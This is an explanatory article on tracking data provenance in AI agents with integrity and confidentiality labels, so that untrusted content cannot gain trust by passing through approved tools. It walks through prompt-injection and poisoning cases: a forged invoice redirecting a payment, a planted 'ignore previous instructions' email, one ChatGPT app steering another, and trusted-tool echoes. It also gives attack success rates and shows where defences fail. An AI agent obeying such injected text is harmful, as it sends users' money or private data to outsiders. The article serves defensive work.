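# Tracking where data came from in AI agents, so that untrusted content does not gain trust by passing through an approved tool

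## Agents, approved tools and untrusted data

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing code or paying a bill, and other software carries them out. Each action goes through a tool, which is a function or service the agent can call. An approved tool is one that the operator (the organisation running the agent) allows the agent to use. Approving a tool that opens a mailbox does not establish who wrote the mail in it. Much of what approved tools return is untrusted content, meaning data that someone outside the user's and the operator's control could have written or altered.

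Provenance tracking methods record where each piece of data in an agent came from and use that record to decide which actions to allow. Most of them borrow from information-flow control, a field of computer security dating from the 1970s, in which software labels data, carries the labels through each computation, and allows or refuses actions based on those labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft developed a formal model of agents for this purpose in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

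### The agent loop

Suppose that a company's accounts department runs an agent with four approved tools.

| Tool | What it does | Who could have written what it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Mail search | Finds messages in the user's mailbox | Anyone who can send the user an email |
| Supplier registry search | Looks up a supplier's details, including its bank account | The company's purchasing staff |
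| Notes | Saves text that the agent can read back later | The agent, drawing on whatever it had read |
| Payment | Sends an amount to an account number | The bank, which returns a confirmation |

A user types "pay the October invoice from Acme". The software around the model sends it the operator's standing instructions (the system message), a description of each tool and the user's request. The model produces only text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. When its text has the structure of a tool call, in this case a mail search for Acme's October invoice, the software parses the call and decides whether to run it. If it runs the call, it adds the result to the conversation history and sends the whole history back to the model, which proposes the next step. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call. The planner is the part of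 the agent that chooses the next tool call, usually by querying the model.

The search returns an email with an invoice for €4,800 and a claim that Acme has changed banks, so payment should go to an account ending in 9914. An outsider sent the email, and Acme's real account, listed in the registry, ends in 2207. If the model copies the account number from the email into a payment call, the money goes to the outsider, even though every tool worked correctly and the operator had approved all of them.

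The notation of Costa and colleagues makes it easy to see what is missing. They write a tool *f* as a function

*f* : D × str\* → D × str

where D is the set of possible states of the datastore (everything that tools can read or change) and str is the set of text strings. A call takes the current datastore and some arguments, and yields a new datastore and a result. So a call can change the world outside the conversation, as a payment does, and what comes back into the conversation is a bare string. Nothing in that string's type records its author. The forged email and the registry entry reach the model as the same kind of object.

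### One sequence of tokens

Each message in the history has a role: system, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. Before each query, the software combines the messages and their role markers into a single string, which the model processes as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models work on. A role shows which channel a message came through but not who wrote it, so the registry entry and the outsider's email both have the role "tool". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from, because the operator's words, the user's and a stranger's all end up in that one sequence.

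An attacker can exploit this by placing instructions in content that the agent is likely to read. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the agent. NIST, the US standards institute, also uses the term agent hijacking. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of those emails contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. Willison coined the term prompt injection in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which a database executes text typed into a web form as part of a command. Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model receives both through a single input.

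The newest models resist most such attempts, but not all. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI systems, had 464 participants attack 13 frontier models. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reported in March that every model was compromised at least once in the more than 272,000 attacks. On a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra an estimated 8.5% chance of falling to at least one of 15 attempts, against 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 are 2.0% within 15 attempts and 0.2% on one, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). But Anthropic put GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0%, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable. Later results on Gray Swan's *Frontier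 Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, include success rates within 15 attacks of 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Repeated attempts also raise the success rate: VentureBeat reported that attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and even at 0.2% per attempt, a thousand attempts would produce about two successes. That is too many for an agent that can make payments, and it is the main reason to want a check outside the model.

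Better resistance would also do little to protect against the Acme email. The Gray Swan benchmark tests whether instructions embedded in untrusted content can redirect an agent toward harmful actions, such as data theft or unauthorised transactions. The forged invoice doesn't need embedded instructions, because it has an account number where invoices usually have one, and the user has asked for a payment that requires one. A model could ignore every instruction in the email and still copy the account number. The difference between 9914 and 2207 is where each came from, and ordinary software can record that and act on it consistently.

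### Integrity, confidentiality and the join

Costa and colleagues attach two labels to data. An integrity label marks whether untrusted sources could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label marks who may read it. The two labels vary independently. The outsider's email is untrusted and private, a public web page is untrusted and public, and the registry entry is trusted and private. System messages are trusted and public by default.

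The simplest integrity scheme has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T below U (written T ⊑ U). Trusted is at the bottom because the order runs from less restricted to more restricted, and data may only flow upward. Trusted data can therefore go anywhere that untrusted data can, but untrusted data cannot go where a policy requires trusted data, as it might for the account field of a payment.

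When a computation combines two pieces of data, the result takes the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label at or above both:

T ⊔ T = T  
T ⊔ U = U  
U ⊔ U = U

A payment memo that draws on both the user's request and the outsider's email is therefore untrusted, however much of it the user wrote. Adding more trusted text never changes that, and only a separate step with its own justification can make untrusted data trusted. Data labeled U may have nothing wrong with it. Acme's genuine invoice would also be labeled U, because it too comes from outside.

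A set of labels with this kind of order, in which every pair has a join, is a join-semilattice. A lattice also has a greatest lower bound for every pair. Label tracking does not need these lower bounds, but most of the literature uses the term "lattice" anyway.

The labels can carry more detail than two values allow. An integrity label can list everyone who could have written the data, and the join is then the union of the lists. If purchasing staff could have written one document and an unknown sender could have written another, both are possible writers of anything that draws on the two. A confidentiality label can list the permitted readers, and the join is then the intersection of the lists. If accounts and purchasing staff may read the registry entry, and accounts staff and the finance director may read the email, only accounts staff may read a note that combines them.

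Pairing the two kinds of label gives a product lattice. With L for public and H for secret, the bottom is (T, L) and the top is (U, H). Some labels have no order between them, such as (T, H) for the registry entry and (U, L) for the web page. Their join is (U, H), which is more restrictive than either. An agent that mixes the two in one document gets text that it should not freely act on or send out.

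### Taint tracking in ordinary programs

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Dorothy Denning presented the lattice as a way to decide whether a program could leak secrets. Under her rule, a statement that computes *c* from *a* and *b* is safe only if the join of the labels of *a* and *b* lies at or below the label of *c*. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, counts her paper among the foundations of the subject. Kenneth Biba applied similar thinking to integrity in a 1977 report for the research organisation MITRE. One of his policies, the low-water mark, lowers a program's integrity level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Costa and colleagues apply a very similar policy to a model's conversation history.

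Perl's taint mode gave programmers a more practical form of the idea. The interpreter marks data that comes from outside the program, such as command-line arguments and user input, and carries the mark to values computed from it. It stops the program if marked data is about to reach an operation like a shell command. This is taint tracking, and it needs only the two labels T and U. A programmer can clear the mark by extracting part of the data with a search pattern. The interpreter does not check whether the pattern validates anything, so even a pattern that matches any text clears the mark. This is an early case of laundering, in which untrusted data comes to count as trusted without justification.

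TaintDroid, which William Enck and colleagues presented in 2010, brought taint tracking to Android phones to protect confidentiality. It marked private data, such as the phone's location, and checked for marked data leaving over the network. Like most practical trackers, it followed explicit flows, where a program copies a value or computes with it, but not implicit flows. For example, if a program sets a variable to 1 only when a secret has a certain value, the variable reveals something about the secret without any part of the secret being copied into it. Costa and colleagues accept the same compromise for agents because they judge that blocking implicit flows as well would forbid so many tool calls that the agent would be of little use.

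Some of these techniques work almost unchanged for agents that write programs instead of single tool calls. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) built an agent that compiles bibliographies in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer-science publications. The function that fetches a DBLP record wraps it in a special type, and the agent's code has no other way to create a value of that type. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only values of that type. If the agent's program tries to write an entry that it made up, the type checker rejects the program before it runs. A payment function could similarly accept only account numbers from the supplier registry.

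Perl's interpreter and TaintDroid could rely on seeing which values went into each result, but a language model does not provide that information. When a program runs `total = price + tax`, the tracker can see that `total` depends on exactly two values and can join their labels. A model that has read the user's request, the registry entry and the outsider's email produces an account number without a record of which inputs went into it. Even if the digits match the registry, the email may have influenced the amount or the decision to pay at all.

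## How an approved tool makes untrusted content look trusted

An operator who approves a mail search tool usually has good reasons, such as that it comes from the company's mail provider and found the right messages in trials. These are reasons to believe that the tool is genuine and runs correctly, but not to trust the people who write the emails.

### Three claims behind one approval

An approval can stand for three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

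| Claim | What could support it | The Acme email |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is genuine | A signature from its publisher | Holds: the company's mail provider published the tool |
| The tool ran correctly | Tests, monitoring, isolation | Holds: it returned the message exactly as the mailbox stored it |
| Someone trusted wrote the content | A record of who could have written it | Fails: an outsider wrote the message |

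Improving the tool would not help here. The more faithfully it copies the email, the more reliably the outsider's account number reaches the model.

A genuine tool can also mishandle data. Many agents reach third-party tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and publishers often sign those tools. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* that a signature proves who published the exact code, but not what it does. They built a signed tool that read text from scanned documents as intended, but also kept documents from earlier calls and added them to its next request to the text-recognition service. A salary sheet could therefore reach a service cleared only for invoices. They tested the tool against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which files and network destinations a tool may use. In its strongest configuration,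 MCPGuard-Dynamic blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted host in all three trials. The hidden transfer succeeded in all three trials under that configuration and the six others, because policy allowed the tool to contact the text-recognition service. A tracker that labels each reply by the current call's inputs can also mislabel the tool's replies, because they may contain data from an earlier call.

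Checks on a tool's origin and behaviour therefore complement each other, but together they cover only the first two rows of the table. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a design for agents that work inside a web browser, sorts tools into three tiers. A tool in the top tier may run directly, but it must have a cryptographically verified origin and behave as it declared. A mail search that returned the forged invoice word for word would meet both conditions.

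A single tool result can also contain text from several authors. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant listing in which the delivery platform supplies the ratings but each restaurant writes its own tags. A user asks the agent to order rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant, and a restaurant rated 3.9 uses its tags to claim a platform rating of 4.9. The agent orders from it instead of a competitor rated 4.5. A second model, which reviews each action before it runs, approves the order because it seems to match the user's request. The same reviewer blocks the order when the tags contain an explicit command to ignore other restaurants.

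Their tests suggest that this weakness is common. The attacker was a language model that could see the agent's reasoning and rewrite its own text up to ten times per case. Without a defence, attacks across six test sets succeeded in an average of 84.7% of cases against Google's open model Gemma 4 31B and 21.6% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In the three sets covering deliveries, in-store services and travel booking, the action reviewer still let through 29.0% to 50.0% of attacks on Gemma. Screening each part of a result against what its author is entitled to state reduced the average success rates to 2.3% for Gemma and 1.1% for Luna. A false value still passes this screening if it suits its field, comes from the expected source and contradicts nothing more trusted. A wrong account number in an invoice from Acme's own hijacked mailbox could meet all three conditions, unless the agent had already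 looked Acme up in the registry.

### Semantic laundering

Content can gain undeserved trust without any attacker. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that agent software confuses how information arrived with why anyone should believe it. They write the warrant of a proposition *P*, meaning its justification, as

warrant(*P*) = ⟨O, I⟩

where O is the set of observations that ground *P*, and I is the set of inference rules that lead from those observations to *P*. A step is epistemically relevant if it adds an observation that was not in O or a validated rule that was not in I. A validated rule is one whose correctness has support from outside the model, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm.

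Semantic laundering occurs when a proposition with weak warrant crosses a boundary, such as a tool call, and the system then treats it as having strong warrant. The proposition's actual warrant has not changed, because nothing along the way had any bearing on whether it is true.

Suppose the accounts agent had a fifth tool, an invoice checker that sends the email to another language model and returns that model's assessment. The checker returns that the new account looks legitimate. The software stores this result under the role "tool", next to the registry entry, and the planner now seems to have two sources for 9914. But the checker received only the email, so O still contains a single observation.

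Romanchuk and Bondar present the general case as a theorem. It assumes that the software treats the agent's statements and tool results as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets statements from language models influence the status of other statements. Circular justification is then unavoidable, because one model's statement can help confirm another's. They add that a stronger model would not help, because it would still produce statements, not observations.

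The proof depends on counting the agent and the checker as the same kind of source. That is reasonable when the checker sees only the email. If the checker also searched bank records the agent had not seen, it could return new observations, which would add warrant by the paper's definition. The paper argues a position and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often real agents make this mistake or how serious the consequences are.

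### Tools that do add warrant

Some approved tools do strengthen a claim, and the definitions allow for them. Three examples from the accounts department show which claims each kind of tool can support.

- **A signature check.** Acme signs its invoices, and a tool checks the signature against a key that Acme handed over when the contract began. A valid result is a new observation: whoever holds Acme's key signed this exact file. It supports the claim that the invoice came from Acme, though Acme's bookkeeper may still have mistyped a number.
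- **A calculator.** It applies a validated rule, arithmetic, and can support the claim that the items on the invoice add up to €4,800. The items themselves are as doubtful as before.
- **The supplier registry.** It provides an observation that the email could not have influenced, namely that purchasing staff recorded an account ending in 2207. This is evidence against the email.

In these cases, the justification for a claim comes from checking a key, doing a calculation or reading a record that outsiders cannot edit. These operations would justify the same claims even if the software ran them without a tool interface. Romanchuk and Bondar's central argument therefore still holds, provided that it means only that crossing the tool boundary adds no justification by itself.

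Romanchuk and Bondar's proposed remedy is less convincing for untrusted content. They divide tools into observers, such as sensors and database queries, computations, such as sorting, and generators, such as language models. Only results from observers and computations may count as observations. A mail search queries a database, so it is an observer. It observes that the mailbox contains a message with the number 9914, not that 9914 is Acme's account number. Software that confuses the two will accept the forged email even if every tool is classified correctly. Their sample code does give strong warrant to an observer's result only when the result has the status "confirmed", and a registry lookup could settle that here. But then the useful information is who could have written each record, which the tool's class does not provide.

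The rule for generators is probably too strict as well. A model that detects forged invoices with a known error rate provides some evidence about whether an invoice is genuine, although an attacker who can send many invoices will look for forgeries it misses.

### Believing a claim and acting on it

Warrant concerns whether to believe something, while authority concerns whether data may cause an action, and an agent can have either without the other. If Acme's genuine invoice arrives with a valid signature, the agent has strong reason to believe that Acme wants €4,800. But Acme has no right to spend its customer's money, so the agent still needs the user's request to make the payment. Conversely, a user who misreads a letter and types "pay €4,800 to the account ending in 9914" is wrong about the account but entitled to order the payment.

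An instruction to forward the top message in a mailbox is neither true nor false, so warrant does not apply, and all that matters is who may give it. Kariyappa and colleagues apply a similar principle to facts. They count a restaurant's claim about its platform rating as a violation even when the rating is correct, because restaurants have no authority to set ratings. Wang and colleagues' survey of provenance in agents likewise separates whether a tool call succeeded from whether its arguments came from trusted or authorised sources.

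Integrity labels mainly describe how much authority data has, not whether it is true. Evidence for a claim may justify changing its label, but usually only for a particular purpose. For example, a signature might be enough to justify using an invoice to set the payment amount, but not to change the account.

### The trusted-tool echo

Approved tools can also return content that the agent gave them. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) uses the term "trusted-tool echo" for cases where a trusted tool returns attacker-controlled content. The agent might use the notes tool to save the account number from the email, then read it back an hour later. Or it might send the email to an approved tool that extracts payment details into separate fields. In both cases, 9914 comes back as the output of a company tool, in a tidier form and without the rest of the email.

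Recording which tool supplied a value does not catch this. Louck tested three models under a strict rule that allowed an action only if the record conclusively linked its data to a trusted source. Echo attacks still succeeded 74% of the time, because the record correctly linked the data to the trusted tool but did not show where the tool had got it.

Louck's alternative gives a tool's output the least trusted label among the arguments and stored items that the agent passed in, so an untrusted number saved as a note is still untrusted when the tool returns it. This applies the join from the previous section to the tool as a whole, without looking inside it.

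However, checking only the inputs would count the forged email as trusted, because the mail search's only input is the query "Acme October invoice", which comes from the user. Louck therefore adds a list of tools that are authoritative for the data they return. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on the list and all its inputs are trusted. The list should include the supplier registry but not the mail search.

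If the agent takes a supplier's name from the email and looks it up in the registry, the combined rule marks the account number as untrusted even though it is correct. The outsider has still influenced the payment by choosing which supplier the company is about to pay, so the rule is less harsh than it sometimes looks.

### Losing the label one step at a time

Companies also build longer chains of approved steps. Workflow platforms such as n8n let them connect steps, called nodes, so that a form submission or a new email starts a series of actions. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Weird Machine Compositors*, two researchers at the security company Pillar Security, describe how such chains turn a stranger's text into a fully authorised action. They call this trust laundering. Their example is an illustration and not a recorded incident, and it has four nodes:

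1. **Form.** A visitor to a public support page types a name, an email address and a question. The platform has untrusted input at this point.
2. **Code node.** It enriches the request, for instance by adding the customer's record. The visitor's text and the company's data now form one object, which later nodes treat as workflow data.
3. **Formatting node.** It turns the object into a reply. The visitor's words are now part of a document that the company's own software produced.
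4. **Outgoing message.** It sends the reply with the company's stored credentials, and the email service sees an ordinary authorised request.

Each node implicitly treats its input as being as trustworthy as its own surroundings, so the code node loses the fact that a stranger wrote part of the data, and no later node restores it. Under the join rule, the object would have been labelled untrusted from that node onwards, and so would the outgoing message. The message would also have carried a confidentiality label from the customer record. Without these labels, a visitor who types another customer's name with their own email address might receive that customer's details, even with no malicious code or instruction involved.

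Cohen and Fogel found a flaw of this kind in n8n's public forms. The software processed some pages twice. The first pass correctly inserted the visitor's answers into the page as plain text. The second pass treated the finished page as the company's own template and ran any expressions in it, so a visitor without an account could get the server to execute code. Someone reviewing either pass alone would have found nothing wrong. n8n fixed the flaw by removing the second pass, which was unnecessary.

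All of this concerns deterministic software, and Cohen and Fogel leave chains that include a language model to later work.

### One app poisoning the context of another

In a chat assistant, the conversation history can serve as the workflow. ChatGPT Apps are third-party programs that run inside a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI launched them in October 2025, and the catalogue grew from 122 apps that December to 888 in May 2026. All the apps in a conversation share its history, so the model can find a flight with one app and add it to a calendar with another. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) investigated whether one app could use the shared history to manipulate another, an attack they call cross-app context poisoning.

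The test used two apps written for it. The attacker's app finds tourist attractions, and the victim's app has a single tool that searches for hotels in a given place. OpenAI provides a documented function that lets an app post a follow-up message to the model, for example to ask for a summary of its results, and 75 of the 888 apps used it. The user first asks for viewpoints near Tokyo. The attractions app returns a genuine list but also posts a message saying that the user really needs to go to Osaka and that hotel searches should use that city. When the user later asks for hotels, the model calls the hotel app with Osaka. A second version of the message tells the model to call the hotel app immediately, although the user has not mentioned hotels.

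Both versions worked on all six ChatGPT models tested, which ranged from o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking. The researchers ran several fresh conversations for each model but report only that the attacks succeeded, not how often. The results are good evidence that the attack is possible, but they give little indication of how reliable it is.

One model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, needed different wording because ChatGPT gave the app's message the role "user" instead of "tool", in effect labelling a third party's text as the user's own. The researchers therefore rephrased the message as if the user were correcting a mistake. They also found two undocumented options in the same function, one that gave a message the priority of a system instruction and one that hid it from the user. No third-party app whose code they could analyse used either option.

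GPT-5.5 Thinking received instructions that the researchers had placed in the structured results of a tool call, but followed none of the variants they tried. It did follow instructions in a tool's description, the text the model reads to learn what the tool is for. An operator who approves a tool may therefore be letting the tool's author give the model instructions before the agent calls any tool.

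Wang, Jha and Lin tested their apps only in their own accounts and never published them. A real attacker's app would have to pass OpenAI's review, although it could fetch new text from its own server afterwards. They reported the problem to OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI ruled it out of scope for its bug bounty programme, which treats prompt injection as a matter of model behaviour. In May, the function and its undocumented options were still available to every app.

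They blame the shared history, which doesn't record which app wrote what. In the long term, they propose recording the source of every entry, giving each app a separate context and requiring permission before one app can affect another. They doubt even this would be fully secure, because something has to read an app's answer before passing it on. If that reader is a language model, the answer can manipulate it. If it is a fixed filter, it can't reliably tell an ordinary list of hotels from one with an instruction hidden in a polite remark.

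The argument is sound for any check that has to judge what a text means, but labels can be applied without that judgement. A label can mark everything from the attractions app with its source, harmless or not, and a rule can then stop that data from setting the city in another app's search. The remaining difficulty, as with the account number, is that the model does not record where it got the word "Osaka".

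### The confused deputy

These cases resemble a problem Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write to that directory because it stored usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for its debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

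The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user. It was a "confused deputy" because it used the company's authority on a file that the user had chosen. The table shows the same division in the later cases.

| Deputy | Authority it has | What someone else supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Tymshare's compiler | Writing to the system directory | The name of the output file |
| The accounts agent | Paying from the company's account | The account number |
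| The last workflow node | Sending with the company's credentials | The recipient and part of the text |
| The model in ChatGPT | Calling every connected app | The city for the hotel search |

A trusted-tool echo makes the confusion harder to notice because the outsider's content now appears to come from one of the deputy's own tools. The signed document reader that Aun and colleagues built misuses its access by design, so it is not a confused deputy. Semantic laundering is also broader than Hardy's confused-deputy problem, since a system can treat a statement as more reliable than it is without anyone gaining power over an action. The invoice checker becomes part of a confused-deputy attack only when the agent pays the outsider because of the checker's opinion.

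Hardy's story was an argument for capabilities. A capability is a token that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no token that allows it, so the attack would fail even if the compiler didn't detect it.

A payment tool that accepts only accounts from the supplier registry applies the same idea. An email cannot contain a valid payee token, so 9914 remains text. But this protects only the account field, and many other fields, such as a restaurant's tags or a customer's question, have no registry. For those, when a tool returns text, the software has to record who could have written it.

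## Labelling data where it enters the agent

When a tool returns text, the software around the model can identify which connection delivered it. Later, the same words may be part of a note or a draft payment, with nothing to link them to their source. The software therefore has to label the text on arrival, and a mistake at that point carries over into every later check.

### What a label can attach to

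Suppose the mail search returns five messages, four from colleagues and one from an outsider. The software can label them at four levels of detail.

| Label on | Effect in this case | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Everything the mail search ever returns is untrusted | Colleagues' messages are untrusted even in searches that find no outside mail |
| The whole result | This result is untrusted because one message came from outside | The four colleagues' messages share the outsider's label |
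| Each item | Only the outsider's message is untrusted | The sender address, which the mail service supplies, gets the same label as the body |
| Each field | The body is untrusted and the sender address is trusted | Someone has to write a rule for every field of every tool |

A coarse label is safe as long as it is the join of the labels on everything it covers. The drawback is label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until most of a run counts as untrusted and the software blocks useful actions.

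Some tools return data too varied for a single label. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) discusses a GitHub tool that reads files from both public and private repositories. The tool could return a confidentiality label with each file, but this relies on its code to classify every repository correctly. Alternatively, its developer could split it into one tool for public files and one for private files. The operator could then set both labels in advance, but the planner would have to know which tool to call.

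Tool descriptions reach the model before it has called any tool, and they need labels too. Each label should list the tool's author as a possible writer. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, also treats tool descriptions as something an attacker may control.

### Reading the origin from the channel

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) classify each field of an email by who produced it. They count the message ID and sender address as trusted because the mail service generates them, and the subject and body as untrusted because the sender writes them.

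Labelling a sender address "trusted" means only that it accurately records where the message came from, not that the sender is honest. An outsider who registers a web domain that resembles Acme's will also have an accurate sender address. The address is useful mainly for choosing the label for the rest of the message, by comparing the address with a list of known correspondents.

Even an email's "From" address needs checking, because the sender's software supplies it. Mail services compare the address with signatures and records that the domain's owner publishes, and the label should depend on the result. The display name, the signature block and a sentence stating that the finance director has approved the new account are all the sender's own words, so they should not affect the label. In general, software should read the origin of data from an authenticated channel and never from the content.

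The same principle applies to tool servers, the programs that provide tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under the protocol's July 2026 revision, a server should identify itself in every result. But MCP's official Python documentation, *mcp types*, describes this identity as self-reported and unverified, and limits its use to display, logging and debugging. An agent that needs to know which server it is talking to should rely on the connection the operator configured.

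The verified sender of a message may not have written all of it. If the finance director forwards the Acme email, the mail service correctly authenticates the director, but the body still contains the outsider's account number. A label that lists possible writers must therefore include unknown outsiders whenever a message might quote or forward someone else. This applies to a large share of business mail, so a colleague's address alone rarely justifies trusting the whole body of a message.

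A label can also be wrong because someone has compromised the channel. If a thief takes over Acme's mailbox, the thief's emails pass the domain checks and carry a label naming Acme as the writer. No later check on labels can detect the error. The policy can still limit the damage by restricting what Acme's emails can do. If they can set the amount of a payment but only the supplier registry can set the account, the thief can inflate an invoice but not redirect the money.

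A compromised tool server is worse because it can fill in every field, including sender addresses. Choi and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that tools and the services behind them are not compromised. Detailed labels do help with the cleanup in a way that a plain "untrusted" label would not. Once Acme reports the theft, the company can search for every note and payment that lists Acme's mailbox as a possible writer.

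### Labels that the tool's server declares

A tool's author usually knows best what the tool reads, so the author seems the natural person to supply the label. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has supported this in a limited form since March 2025. According to a post on the official MCP blog, authors can attach four yes-or-no annotations to a tool. Three describe its effects: whether it only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, and whether repeating a call is harmless. The fourth, `openWorldHint`, marks whether the tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties. It is the closest of the four to an integrity label, and the post recommends treating anything that counts as external for a given tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

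All four are only hints. The specification requires clients (the software on the agent's side) to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. Under the final text, each client decides how much weight to give them. In practice, most clients trust any installed server and make no further distinction. This repeats the mistake of treating approval as trust, and the mistake now affects the label too.

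If an unknown server declares that its output comes from the open world, a client can safely mark that output as untrusted, because a false declaration would only make the agent more cautious than necessary. But the client needs independent grounds to believe a closed-world declaration before relaxing any check.

Because these annotations belong to the tool, they cannot distinguish a colleague's message from an outsider's in the same search. SEP-1913, a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would extend annotations to results. According to a summary in the discussion of a related proposal, Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, it includes marks for sensitive, private and open-world data, a warning of malicious activity, and an attribution field that records sources. Each item in a mixed result, such as a list of search hits, could have its own marks. According to a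 Model Context Protocol (2026) post, sensitivity could rise but not fall during a session and attributions would accumulate, which amounts to taking joins.

SEP-1913 dates from November 2025. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which sets the agenda of the group reviewing such proposals, still listed it as a draft in April 2026. The charter also leaves open whether results should have annotations. Adopting SEP-1913 would let servers pass on information they have about their data, but the labels would still come from the server, which could falsely mark a stranger's text as internal.

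### Tools without a label

Many MCP servers come without annotations, so clients need a default for unlabelled tools. If clients treat these tools as trusted, every new tool works immediately, but a forgotten label goes unnoticed until an attacker exploits it. If clients treat them as untrusted, a forgotten label leads to a refused payment, the user complains, and someone fixes it. The untrusted default is better for an agent that can make consequential tool calls, because people notice missing labels before they cause a loss. The accounts department would have to mark the supplier registry as trusted once, but this takes little work, and someone ought to make that decision deliberately anyway.

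An operator tired of the refusals this default causes may mark everything as trusted in one go. Confidentiality needs its own cautious default that treats an unlabelled source as secret and an unlabelled destination as public.

Under MCP's written defaults, a tool without annotations counts as open-world, able to modify things and potentially destructive. But according to the official blog post, clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults, so operators need to check what their own client does.

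### Labels held by a gateway

An operator can avoid relying on the server's declarations by keeping the labels in a gateway, a program that every call between the agent and its tool servers must pass through. Ntousakis's system, SAMOS, does this. The tool's developer or the company's administrator gives each tool one label for the confidentiality of what it reads and another for the places it writes to, each either high or low. The gateway also keeps a current level for the whole session.

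Ntousakis applied SAMOS to a known attack on GitHub's MCP server. A user asks the agent to handle the open issues in a public repository, where anyone can post. In one issue, an attacker requests a description of the repository author's other projects on the public front page. Without protection, the agent reads the user's private repositories and publishes what it finds. With SAMOS, reading the public issues gives the session a low level, and the gateway then refuses the private read. This is a single example, and the thesis reports no success rates across different attacks or ordinary tasks.

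The rule is also unusual for a confidentiality system, because reading public data and then private data leaks nothing by itself. Under Denning's lattice, the session would rise to the high level and the software would block only the final step, publishing to a low destination. SAMOS refuses earlier because it effectively uses "public" to mean "untrusted". That works for issues on a public website but not for the mailbox, where the outsider's email is both private and untrusted. The mail search would have a high reading level, and nothing would mark the account number ending in 9914 as an outsider's.

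### Labels backed by a signature

A signature can show who vouches for a label. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) presents mcp-attested, in which a server publishes a short signed document stating its identity and the highest sensitivity of data it may handle. Before the first call, the agent's software checks the signature against a fixed list of keys and confirms that the signer may vouch for that level. The operator also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server, and so can accept a mail server without accepting its tool for deleting messages. The stricter of the product's two versions blocks the connection if a check fails, while the other issues a warning and lets the agent's software decide whether to continue.

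Metere works for Enclawed, the company that makes the product, and tested it with inputs from a language model instructed to attack it. The software rejected all 27,025 distinct tool names that were not on the list and all 14,378 forged documents. Exact name matching and digital signatures should block such inputs almost by design, so the tests mainly serve to find programming errors. They revealed one in an earlier version, which did not properly tie a document to its server's address.

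These checks do not label the content. Metere says that mcp-attested does not control what passes through a connection once it is accepted. The project began as a way to connect an agent to Google's Gmail server, and the forged Acme invoice could arrive through that connection with every check passed. Signed admission is good evidence that the tool is genuine, which is the first of the three claims behind an approval, but the operator still needs a separate integrity label for each message.

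### When many writers share one origin

Credentials are useful for labelling only if they distinguish trusted parties from untrusted ones. WebMCP, a draft web standard, lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. Under *WebMCP-Phalanx*, the browser issues a credential for each tool that a page registers, and a tool without a valid one counts as untrusted. But browsers identify scripts by origin, which is roughly the address of the site, and a site's own code shares that origin with the advertising and analytics scripts it loads. The browser therefore issues a valid credential for a tool registered by any script in the page, even a compromised advertising script.

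The credentials prevented scripts from interfering with each other's tools. Attacks that overwrote or removed another script's tool succeeded in all 20 trials without credentials and in none with them. But when instructions were hidden in tool descriptions, 71 of 80 attacks got through with labels alone, compared with 69 of 80 with no defence. When the instructions were in content that tools returned, 38 attacks got through with labels alone and 42 with no defence. The browser assigns the label when a script registers the tool, before the tool has returned any content.

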